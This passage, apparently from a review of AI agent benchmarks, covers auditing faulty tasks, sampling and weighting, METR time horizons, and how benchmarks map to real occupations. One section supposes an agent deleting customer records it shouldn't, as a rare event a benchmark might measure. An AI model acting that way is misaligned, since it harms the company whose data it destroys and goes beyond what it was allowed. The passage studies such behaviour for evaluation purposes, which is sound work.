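### Several auditors find more than one

BenchGuard, which Tu and colleagues used on ScienceAgentBench, is simpler. It puts the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings into a single prompt and asks a model to look for contradictions between them.

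BenchGuard itself found the 12 confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench, so finding them again proves little. BixBench, a benchmark of bioinformatics tasks, is a fairer test because experts had already re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 faults. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of them exactly (54.2%), and five models together identified 20 (83.3%). The whole audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes.

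The five models also produced 383 findings on those 50 tasks, including repeats of the same fault by different models. In less than an hour, Tu and colleagues sorted through the 272 that didn't match any expert revision. Most were low-priority warnings or questions of scientific judgment, but 24 appeared to identify real contradictions in five tasks. One of these tasks requires all significant genes, but its reference solution silently drops two samples from the data. All five models flagged this, but the expert reviewers hadn't.

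Wang and colleagues ran their own system on the same 50 tasks, also with Opus 4.6. It found 15 of the 24 faults, two more than BenchGuard, and half of its findings matched a revision exactly, compared with 39% for BenchGuard. On ScienceAgentBench, each system found 10 of the 12 faults. Adding models seems to help more than using a more elaborate procedure, though 24 faults are too few to be sure.

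### From Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1

Buchanan and colleagues combined model auditors, user reports and human decisions to review all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their changes became version 2.1.

For each task, one agent gathers the task files, records of earlier runs and any user reports. An auditing agent then decides whether the task is faulty, names the type of fault and proposes a repair. A third agent runs the reference solution, challenges the diagnosis and checks whether the repair addresses the cause. Only the maintainers can add the repair to the benchmark.

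The review led to repairs in 28 tasks, or 31% of the benchmark. Of these, 11 had appeared in an earlier audit by the Chinese AI company Z.ai, 5 came from public reports, and 14 were new (two tasks came from more than one source).

| Type of fault | Tasks | Share of the 28 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and grader disagree | 16 | 57% | The grader requires a database file to stay identical, and the instruction doesn't say so |
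| Drift | 12 | 43% | The task depends on a video on YouTube |
| Environment | 8 | 29% | Installing the software needs more memory than the task allows |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some tasks had several faults.

For tasks with too little time, memory or processing power, Buchanan and colleagues required a repaired budget of at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader need. If those use up to 4 GB of memory, for example, the task gets at least 6 GB. The margin keeps a correct solution from failing because the machine is running slightly slower than usual. They chose one rule for all tasks because tuning each budget separately would have required many runs and a subjective decision every time. The rule guarantees enough time to run a finished solution, but not necessarily enough for an agent to find one.

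Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the original and repaired versions. The repairs hardly changed the agents' ranking (the 95% confidence interval for the rank correlation was 0.881 to 0.979), but raised their average pass rate across all 89 tasks by about 4 percentage points.

Five tasks account for most of that gain. In one, `polyglot-c-py`, the agent must write a file that works as a program in both C and Python. The old test required the folder to contain only that file, so an agent failed if it left behind a compiled copy from its own testing. The pass rate rose from 5% to 80% once the test stopped checking for other files.

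Strong agents gained more from the repairs than weak ones. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, and an agent that can rarely solve a hard task gains little when the task's grader improves. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on version 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the general trend and rose three places in the ranking.

### How good was the workflow?

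The workflow flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which were on the maintainers' final list of repairs, and missed 8 others on that list. Its precision was therefore 57.1% and its recall 71.4%. Picking 35 tasks at random would give an expected precision of 31%, so the flags are useful, but a person still has to check them. The recall is probably too high because the workflow helped create the list of repairs.

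The measured precision may be an underestimate, because a flagged task can be faulty even if nobody repaired it. Wang and colleagues' system flagged major faults in seven Terminal-Bench tasks that were not among the 28 the maintainers repaired. The team's own reviewers confirmed at least one fault in six of the seven, so version 2.1 probably still has some bad tasks.

The strong auditing models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed well on which tasks were faulty and why (Cohen's kappa of 0.80). Cheaper models agreed moderately on whether a task was faulty but poorly on whether the cause was drift (0.21 to 0.41). This is unsurprising, since a web address in a file looks the same whether or not the page still exists. Buchanan and colleagues rely on running the reference solution to detect drift.

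They also tried the workflow on Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from 29 other benchmarks, while it was still in development. The workflow flagged 14 of 34 randomly chosen tasks, and the Harbor team confirmed 12 of the 14 (86%). This is a better test than the one on Terminal-Bench because the team reviewed all 34 tasks by hand, including those without a flag. Their review also turned up faults that the workflow had missed:

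- a wrong reference answer in a biology task
- a grader that gave different results on different runs
- a question with two plausible answers
- two bugs in shared grading code, which affected 13 tasks between them

Reviewers need to know biology to spot a wrong answer in a biology task, and they need to run a grader several times to see that it is unstable. Reading the task files more carefully might not have revealed either problem.

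### Three traps

An audit that looks only at failed attempts can find false fails but not false passes, so its corrections can only raise scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks its model kept failing. User reports probably have the same bias, because people rarely complain when a bad solution passes. False passes also distort scores. After Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 tasks, the pass rate fell on 10 of them, though some of these drops are small enough to be chance. The largest drop was in `overfull-hbox`, from 53% to 37%. A fault in the old environment had left the grader without the correct text to compare against, so it had accepted wrong answers. Auditors should therefore review a sample of passes as well as the failures.

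Deleting faulty tasks also makes a benchmark easier, because faults are more common in hard tasks. The new average therefore can't be treated as a corrected version of the old one. Suppose an agent can do 90% of a benchmark's 60 easy tasks and half of its 40 hard ones, or 74% overall. If someone deletes 5 easy and 20 hard tasks because of bad graders, the same agent scores 79% on the rest, even with perfect grading.

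On Terminal-Bench, much of the score gain from deleting flagged tasks seems to come from losing hard ones. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82.2% on version 2.0. Its score rose to 90.8% when Wang and colleagues dropped every task their system had flagged, and to 87.7% when they dropped only those with major faults. Version 2.1 keeps all 89 tasks and repairs 28 of them, and the same agent scores only 83.4% on its public leaderboard. The comparison is rough, because the runs were separate and the flagged and repaired tasks only partly overlap.

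The third trap is that a model used as an auditor may miss the same faults as the models being tested. If an instruction is ambiguous but most models interpret it the same way, the auditor will probably interpret it that way too and not flag it. If the reference answer contains a mistake that models commonly make, the auditor may accept it. A low rate of flags would then be misleading, because the remaining faults are the ones that models don't detect.

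There is little direct evidence on how large this effect is. Buchanan and colleagues tested both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as auditors. Opus 4.6 gained unusually much from the repairs, but GPT-5.4 gained less than the trend. On BixBench, combining models from three developers raised the number of faults found from 13 to 20, so at least some of the faults that one model misses can be found by another. To find faults that all models miss, people must also review tasks that no model has flagged, as the Harbor team did.

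### Filter, repair or retire

A maintainer can filter out a bad task, repair it or retire the whole benchmark. Filtering is the quickest. The maintainer doesn't have to decide what the task should have required, and can't introduce new errors into it. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified this way. But filtering shrinks the benchmark and changes its mix of work, and if a type of task is hard to grade, filtering may remove most tasks of that type.

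To repair a task instead of removing it, a maintainer has to decide which part is wrong. When an instruction and a test disagree, the maintainer can either add the missing requirement to the instruction or make the test accept any correct solution. Z.ai usually added the requirement in Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, its version of the benchmark, while Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changes the test. Buchanan and colleagues argue that adding the grader's expectations to the instruction gives away part of the solution and makes the task easier.

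That is a good reason to change the test when the requirement is arbitrary, such as the name of a hidden file. When the requirement is reasonable, it makes more sense to state it in the instruction. The database task in the table above asks the agent to speed up a query, and someone who wants a faster query presumably doesn't want the data altered. Version 2.1 keeps the requirement that the data stay unchanged and adds it to the instruction. The pass rate went from 50% to 43%, so stating the requirement didn't make the task easier, though a change of that size could be chance.

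A repair can also favor one harness. Z.ai's version adds a note to five tasks telling the agent that it can't view images and shouldn't open them with a particular tool. The note helps models without image input but is wrong for models that have it. Version 2.1 has no such changes.

Retiring tasks is the best choice when the fault can't be repaired, such as when models have already memorized the solutions. It also makes sense when repairing the tasks would take more work than writing new ones. But it breaks the record of progress unless someone also runs older models on the replacements.

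Each of these choices changes what a score means, so a score needs a version number. Someone who reads that an agent got 58% on "Terminal-Bench 2" can't tell whether it ran on 2.0, Z.ai's version or 2.1. Z.ai reports that its changes to the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, a gain that could be mistaken for progress from one model to the next. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a digital fingerprint of every task and a public list of changes. Anyone could then check which tasks an agent attempted and rerun older agents on the tasks that changed.

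## Which tasks should a benchmark contain, and in what proportions?

Repairing tasks and closing loopholes makes each verdict more reliable. But a score is an average, so it also depends on how many tasks of each type the benchmark contains. In the earlier notation, a type's share of the benchmark, $b_k$, can differ from its share of the work the score should represent, $w_k$.

### Whose work, and how to count it

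Whoever sets the weights $w_k$ must decide whose work to include, what to count, and over what period. Suppose a bookkeeper spends the 160 working hours of one month on three jobs.

| Job | Tasks | Hours | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an invoice (4 minutes each) | 1,200 | 80 | 98.7% | 50% |
| Reconciling a bank account (4 hours each) | 15 | 60 | 1.2% | 37.5% |
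| Preparing a tax return (20 hours) | 1 | 20 | 0.1% | 12.5% |

An agent that can only enter invoices could do nearly 99% of a job's tasks but only half of its work in hours. Counting tasks makes sense for a company that wants to know how often its users' requests will succeed, while counting hours is better for estimating how much labor an agent could save. If the target includes several occupations, one can also weight them by pay. Wang and colleagues weight occupations across the whole US either by number of workers or by that number times the median salary.

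Weighting tasks by risk gives different proportions. If a wrong tax return costs more than a thousand mistyped invoices, the tax return may deserve the most weight, even though it is a tiny share of the tasks. The sampling period matters too, because a sample from a month without a tax return would miss that task. People also change what they ask agents to do as the agents improve, so last year's weights may be out of date.

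A benchmark can also select tasks by asking workers what they want to hand over. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, start from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like an AI agent to take over each duty in their occupation. They kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages, and ended up with 35. The resulting tasks are very different from those in GDPval, which are selected by economic value. Reporters most wanted help with checking facts against source material, so in one JobBench task the agent compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance. In GDPval, the agent instead edits a story from sources that someone has already collected.

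### Where the tasks come from

Benchmark designers rarely have a list of all the work they want a benchmark to represent, so they draw tasks from an available pool, called the sampling frame. Each of the common sampling frames leaves out some of that work.

| Sampling frame | Example | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public code repositories | SWE-bench | Private code, and work that never becomes a merged change |
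| Tasks written by experts | JobBench | Confidential work, and routine work that experts don't think to write down |
| Paid freelance projects | SWE-Lancer | Work that depends on knowing the company, or that is hard to define in a contract |
| Logs of real use | Companies' records of what their staff ask agents to do | Work that people don't give to agents |
| Occupational catalogues | O*NET, the US government's list of occupations and duties | The files, instructions and standards that turn a duty into a task |

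Users learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it, so usage logs underrepresent those tasks, even though logs seem the most realistic source of tasks. A high success rate in the logs may therefore mean only that people have become good at choosing what to delegate. The success rate could also stay flat as agents improve, because users may try harder jobs.

A catalogue avoids this problem because it lists duties whether or not anyone delegates them. Wang and colleagues took 5,806 descriptions of tasks that involve using a computer from O*NET. To turn one of these, "prepare adjusting journal entries", into a benchmark task, someone has to invent a company, its accounts and a reason for the adjustment, and those choices determine how hard the task is. Li and colleagues combined frames, using the catalogue and the survey to choose duties and then recruiting experts to write the tasks.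 They still needed documents for the agent to work on. In the main half of the benchmark, about half of the files come from public records and the rest are synthetic.

### Coverage is not representativeness

Coverage is the share of the target's kinds of work that a benchmark includes at least once. Representativeness is how closely the benchmark's proportions match the target's. Suppose the target consists of ten kinds of work, each making up 10%. Benchmark A has 91 tasks of one kind and one task of each of the other nine. Benchmark B has 20 tasks of each of five kinds and none of the rest. A has 100% coverage and B has 50%, but B's proportions are closer to the target's. Matching the target would require replacing 81 of A's 100 tasks, but only 50 of B's.

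Benchmark B gives no information about half of the work. Benchmark A gives a little information about every kind of work, but a single task isn't enough to show whether an agent is good at that kind. A claim that a benchmark "covers" many occupations is therefore weak unless it comes with the number of tasks in each.

### Filters that bend the sample

Benchmarks leave out many of the candidate tasks in their sampling frames. The tasks they keep usually have an automatic grader, include everything the agent needs, cost little to run, and are hard for current models.

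Wang and colleagues think agent benchmarks contain so much programming because its instructions are easy to write and its results are easy to check. Choosing tasks that are easy to check probably makes scores too high. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, and an automatic grader can supply that reward. As METR (2026) points out, developers can therefore train on anything that a benchmark can grade automatically. Choosing tasks this way may also exaggerate the rate of progress. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability has sped up since 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

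Requiring tasks to be self-contained removes a lot of what makes work difficult. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) describes work by its persistence (whether the responsibility continues after delivery) and its openness (how much the agent has to find out along the way). A typical benchmark task is low on both. The agent writes the report and the test ends, whereas at work a manager might object to it and the figures might change a week later. The requirement also tends to raise scores, though less reliably, because it also removes colleagues who could answer a question or catch a mistake before it matters.

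Long tasks are especially likely to be left out of a benchmark because of their cost. METR describes building tasks and timing people on them as extremely expensive, and timing someone on a two-week task costs far more than on a one-hour task. Agents usually do worse on longer tasks, so leaving them out raises the score.

Keeping only tasks that current models fail lowers scores and distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each pass 600 of 1,000 candidate tasks. They both pass 500, they both fail 300, and each passes 100 that the other fails. If the benchmark contains only the 400 tasks that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 25%, though they are equally good on the full set. A newer model that passes everything A passed and 100 more tasks also scores 25%, so a real gain of 10 points over A looks like a gain of 25. Some of A's failures were also bad luck, so A would probably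 score above zero on a second run.

The filter also concentrates broken tasks. If 50 of the 1,000 candidates are impossible, their share rises from 5% to 12.5%.

Li and colleagues used almost the reverse filter. They ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the runs together satisfied more than 90% of the grading rubric. This removes tasks with impossible requirements, but also any task still too hard for every agent. The benchmark is still hard because the filter combines the successes of many runs. The best agent scored 45.9% on the main set.

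Some filters raise scores and others lower them, so the net bias is hard to predict. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field but does not know by how much. Benchmark authors can at least report how many candidate tasks each filter removed, and the pass rate before removing the easy ones.

### Reweighting a score

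If the categories are right and only their proportions are wrong, anyone with the results for each category can correct the average. Suppose a benchmark has 80 coding tasks, of which an agent passes 70%, and 20 office tasks, of which it passes 30%. The reported score is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, or 62%. For a company whose work is 10% coding and 90% office work, the estimate is

$$0.1 \times 70\% + 0.9 \times 30\% = 34\%.$$

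This is the same as giving each task a weight equal to its category's share of the target divided by its share of the benchmark. A coding task gets 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, and an office task gets 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The new estimate rests mostly on 20 tasks, so it is less certain than one from 100 equally weighted tasks. Survey statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.125^2 + 20 \times 4.5^2} \approx 25.$$

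The 95% margin of error doubles, from about ±9 percentage points to about ±18. Adding another 80 coding tasks would leave the effective sample at about 25, while adding 20 office tasks would raise it to about 49. The company can therefore improve its estimate with the least effort by writing more office tasks.

Reweighting assumes that the benchmark's tasks in a category represent the real tasks in that category. The filters make this doubtful. If the 20 office tasks are all spreadsheet edits with a checkable answer, success on them is weak evidence that an agent can arrange a meeting between people who disagree. If the agent succeeds at only 15% of the company's real office work, the true figure is 20.5%, and reweighting has moved the estimate in the right direction but not far enough. Reweighting can also make an estimate less accurate, because it puts most of the weight on the category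 with the fewest tasks, and those tasks may be the least typical.

Dividing the work more finely makes the assumption safer. For example, a benchmark could separate spreadsheets from scheduling, or a reporter's fact-checking from their editing. But each category then has fewer tasks, and if a category has none, weighting can't make up for the gap.

### Near-duplicate tasks

The effective sample is also smaller than the task count when many tasks come from one template. An author can turn "find the cheapest flight from Paris to Rome" into a hundred tasks by changing the cities. Whether an agent passes them depends mostly on whether it can use the booking site, so the other 99 tasks add little information beyond the first.

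If each template produces *m* tasks, and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same template, then *n* tasks are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 tasks from 10 templates and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 18. Duplicates also give one skill more weight than anyone intended, and a mistake in the template becomes a mistake in every copy.

Some benchmarks have much less variety than their size suggests. WorkArena, a benchmark of office work in a web browser, has 16,833 tasks by Wang and colleagues' count. They sampled its tasks in small batches and stopped at 300, when new batches added almost no new categories of work.

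METR's suite has about 230 software tasks in about 80 families, with up to 20 similar tasks in a family. METR (2026) weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, which is a compromise between counting all 16 in full and counting the family as one task. To calculate margins of error, METR repeatedly resamples the results, drawing whole families first, then tasks, then attempts, so that a large family can't make the result look more certain than it is.

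### Time horizons

A plain pass rate depends heavily on how many short tasks a benchmark has. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced another way to correct for the mix of tasks, the time horizon. This is the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, estimated by modeling how success declines as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that contractors attempt most of the tasks under timed conditions, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, and relies on estimates where it has no reliable human time. The agent then attempts each task several times. If *t* is the length of a task, METR models the probability of success as

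$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}},$$

and finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls with length.

According to the formula, an agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87, about the average on METR's original suite, has an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task. It would score about 73% on a benchmark with 80% 15-minute tasks and 20% eight-hour tasks, and about 36% with the proportions reversed, even though its horizon is the same. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes, so the horizon depends heavily on the chosen level of reliability.

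A two-hour horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents are usually much faster on tasks they can do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

The method only makes sense if longer tasks are harder. METR found that this doesn't hold for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which mostly shows that the length of a video has little to do with how hard a question about it is. The price of a freelance job is also a poor substitute for its length, at least on SWE-Lancer, where OpenAI's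 o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. METR still has no explanation for this.

### The kind of task still matters

A time horizon corrects for a benchmark's mix of short and long tasks, but not for the kind of work they involve. METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks in 2025. The best models then had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating websites and desktop programs, where they were growing at a similar rate but about two years behind. The figure for desktop programs is especially rough because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

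Even for software, the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time of the best horizon, measured since 2023, fell from 165 to 131 days. Most of the changes came from the new tasks and from chance. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them, and concludes that it needs to define the distribution it wants to measure.

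Long tasks are scarce. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of those 31. Only 5 of the 228 take 16 hours or more, and METR labels any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

### Critics of METR's suite

*How to game the METR plot* objects that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025, so a model that happened to be good at a few of their topics could score much higher. Later results give this some support. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon without the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, the horizon fell by about 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7, and nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the model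 may simply be good at this kind of optimization problem. If so, a few tasks changed the result this much without any cheating.

METR acknowledges that its time horizon estimates are imprecise, with margins of error that have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and says that small differences between models mean little. It argues that the long-run growth rate matters more than any one model's horizon. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the growth rate, and a factor of two is small when horizons range from seconds to hours.

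An independent reanalysis mostly supports this. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) changed how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. METR's own work suggests an error in the other direction. Its longest tasks probably take less time than recorded, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for that might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

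The growth rate is reliable only if the errors are similar for short and long tasks. If stronger people worked on the harder tasks, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too low relative to the others, which would make the trend wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

Other critics think the suite contains the wrong kind of work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic grading favors clear-cut tasks over the messy ones in real jobs. He compares benchmark horizons with records of how staff at Google and OpenAI use agents. In those records, agents reached 80% success only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment for faulty requests and tools. The 80% horizons he extrapolates from METR's results are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

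Task selection probably doesn't explain all of this gap. METR's contractors start each task without background knowledge, and according to Naam, a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A job that METR records as taking 150 minutes could then appear in a company's records as 15. Even the full factor of ten would leave a gap of three to four times. The benchmark figure is also extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured directly.

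METR agrees with much of the criticism. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, compares a horizon to what a new hire or contractor could do, and reports that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. The main dispute is whether the gap between benchmark tasks and real work is growing. If real work is harder by a constant factor, progress on it follows the benchmark trend with a delay. Naam claims that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. In 2025, METR said that it didn't know whether the gap was constant or widening, and a few months of one company's data can't settle the question.

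*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic problem with reading the trend as growth in capability. It argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Minutes are equal units of time, but going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller improvement in capability than going from eight to sixteen. METR similarly warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work agents can automate.

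METR has since changed its sample of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Adding tasks that need judgment changed the results, but some capabilities still grew exponentially.

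### When a benchmark should be unrepresentative

A representative sample works poorly for studying rare events. Suppose one in 10,000 requests gives an agent an opportunity to delete a company's customer records. A benchmark with 500 randomly chosen requests has only about a 5% chance of including even one. It makes more sense to write 500 tasks that all present the opportunity and count how often the agent deletes something it shouldn't.

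Suppose one request in 10,000 puts an agent in a situation where it might delete records, and the agent deletes them in 10% of the benchmark tasks that reproduce that situation. The expected rate in use is then 0.1 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000 requests, so reporting that the agent deletes records 10% of the time would be badly misleading. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the situation arises, so that figure has to come from another source, such as logs. If the possible harm is large enough, even a rough estimate may be enough to act on.

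METR estimates that a benchmark would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them, to find the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. Tests written around likely causes of failure can reveal problems with fewer tasks, but they don't measure how common those problems are.

A narrow benchmark is also better for finding out why an agent fails. If an agent does badly on a realistic office task, the cause could be a misread table, a forgotten instruction or a wrong click. A set of tasks that differ only in the size of the table would show whether tables are the problem. But nobody's job consists of such tasks, so the score doesn't show how well the agent will do at work.

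An agent's weakest skills can also matter more than its average performance for forecasting. METR notes that when AI could automate a whole field, such as AI research, probably depends on the skills that are automated last. An average over typical tasks could rise for years while one necessary skill hardly improves. Someone forecasting that date should oversample the skills at which agents are worst, but not report the result as an estimate of average performance.

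## How closely do existing benchmarks match real work?

Reweighting can fix a benchmark's proportions only if the benchmark contains some tasks of every important kind. Wang and colleagues show which kinds are missing by mapping 43 agent benchmarks onto O\*NET and comparing the results with 2024 employment and pay figures.

### How the mapping worked

Wang and colleagues use two sets of categories. The first, which they call domains, has 23 job families, such as management or legal work, which divide into occupations and then into duties. The second, which they call skills, has 41 work activities, such as "getting information", that occur in many occupations.

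The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, many of them nearly alike, so the study mapped a sample of 10,288. For large benchmarks, it followed the rule used on WorkArena and stopped sampling when new batches added almost no new categories. It probably also used a fixed sample size, because 22 of the 25 benchmarks it sampled from contribute exactly 300 tasks. WebShop, with 12,251 online shopping tasks, counts as much as a smartphone benchmark with 340. This keeps a few huge, repetitive benchmarks from dominating the results, but it means that the study's percentages don't describe the full pool of tasks.

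To check the stopping rule, the researchers shuffled each benchmark's sample 500 times and reapplied the rule each time. It usually stopped at a similar point, such as after about 14 tasks on WebShop. But shuffling the sampled tasks can't reveal a category that appears only in unsampled tasks.

GPT-5 compared each task's instruction with a list of the categories and named every category that applied. It found no valid domain for about 9% of the tasks and no valid skill for about 4%.

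The paper gives two different accounts of the manual check of this sorting. In the main text, two people checked 90 examples, and agreement with the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three people checked 20 examples from each benchmark, and agreement was 92% for domains and 93% for skills. In both accounts, the checkers graded GPT-5's answers instead of sorting the tasks themselves, which probably raised the agreement. An error rate of around 10% is too small to explain a heavy concentration in one field, but it makes the figures for very small categories rough.

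### What the benchmarks contain

Because benchmark tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, other fields with a lot of computer work get very little attention.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column is a share of 19,179 examples. That is more than the 10,288 tasks in the sample, presumably because a task that fits several job families counts once in each. On that reading, 43 benchmarks together have only about 60 examples of legal work. If an agent passed half of the pooled examples, the margin of error would be about ±13 percentage points, which doesn't account for whether the examples resemble what lawyers do.

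Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Getting information and working with computers dominate, while dealing with other people gets little attention. Wang and colleagues stress that the two dominant activities together represent less than 5% of employment, although the separate figures they give, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. They divide employment among 41 activities, so the average share is 2.4%, and neither activity falls below it. The problem is how little room these two leave in the benchmarks for the other 39.

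### How much does coverage tell us?

Across all 43 benchmarks, the tasks touch 56.5% of the domain categories and 85.4% of the skill categories. These percentages match 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities, so they seem to have been calculated at these broad levels, even though the study's formula for coverage refers to complete paths down to the catalogue's finest level. Coverage of the 743 occupations that involve computer use would probably be much lower.

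A single task is enough to cover a category, so the 85.4% is compatible with the lopsided distribution of skills. The 56.5% is also hard to interpret as a score, because a benchmark of office software shouldn't be penalized for omitting physical jobs, and O\*NET includes some, such as roofing, that no desktop agent could do.

Coverage also depends on how many tasks were available to map. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work, are private, so the study includes only nine. They cover 5 job families and 7 activities. The 220 public tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, cover 11 families and 24 activities. The study didn't map the other Remote Labor Index projects, so these counts don't establish that GDPval is twice as broad.

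Another difficulty is that GPT-5 read only the instruction, which may not reveal what the work involves. The appendix gives the example of a request to build a music recommendation system, which could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because it requires programming. A request to "update the forecast" could mean changing one cell of a spreadsheet or spending a morning finding out why two departments disagree. The files and the agent's steps would help distinguish these possibilities, but the mapping didn't include them.

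A task can be labeled correctly without being typical of its category. About 27% of the benchmark tasks need only one skill, and only 8.5% span more than three job families. Wang and colleagues note that many benchmarks simplify the work, so a task can count as accounting and still leave out most of what makes accounting hard. The mapping is good evidence that some fields are nearly absent from benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that benchmarks measure the remaining fields well.

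### Does coding skill carry over?

One reply is that the concentration in programming does little harm, because programming is useful in many other jobs. An agent that writes good code can clean a spreadsheet, search a folder of contracts or rename a thousand photos. Wang and colleagues accept that better coding could speed up other kinds of work.

Agents' behavior on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, gives some support for this. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to other software instead of clicking through windows. It did well where the applications had a clear structure that a program could use, but worse when an important constraint was visible only on screen. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about evenly between the two methods and completed more tasks. However, the comparison uses only one run per model, and Opus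 may have done better for other reasons.

On JobBench's main set, models that are strong in computing and mathematics tend to be strong in other fields, so a coding benchmark probably helps to separate good agents from poor ones. It is less useful for estimating how well an agent will do in another field. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 39.4% in computing and mathematics, 30.5% in management and 50.2% in arts and media.

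Training a model specifically for code doesn't seem to help in every field either. In the same harness, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding variant, beat the general model GPT-5.2 by 3.5 points in computing but trailed it by 6.6 points in management. These differences could easily be chance, because the main set has only 65 tasks across all fields and the two models are from different generations. Still, the reply supports using coding scores to rank agents more than it supports leaving management and legal work out of benchmarks.

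Benchmark scores are least useful for predicting how agents will perform in jobs that depend on other people. Wang and colleagues examined records of agents' attempts and found that agents did best at self-contained activities, such as analysis and producing a result, and had more trouble finding the right information or coordinating with others. Getting better at programming won't necessarily help an agent notice that a client has asked for two incompatible things.

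### Benchmarks built around real work

Several newer benchmarks are based on evidence about what people do or ask agents to do. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index focus on economically valuable work, while JobBench starts from workers' preferences and OSWorld 2.0 from computer workflows. The most recent, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), uses requests people had made to personal AI assistants.

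| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the tasks | What the main score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | Professionals in 44 occupations | How often an agent's work beats or ties a professional's |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Paid freelance projects | Share of projects a client would accept |
| JobBench | 130 | Duties that workers want to delegate | Average share of rubric points |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | Workflows researched by trained annotators | Share of tasks completed in full |
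| ShellBench | 100 | Requests to personal assistants | Share of attempts that meet every criterion |

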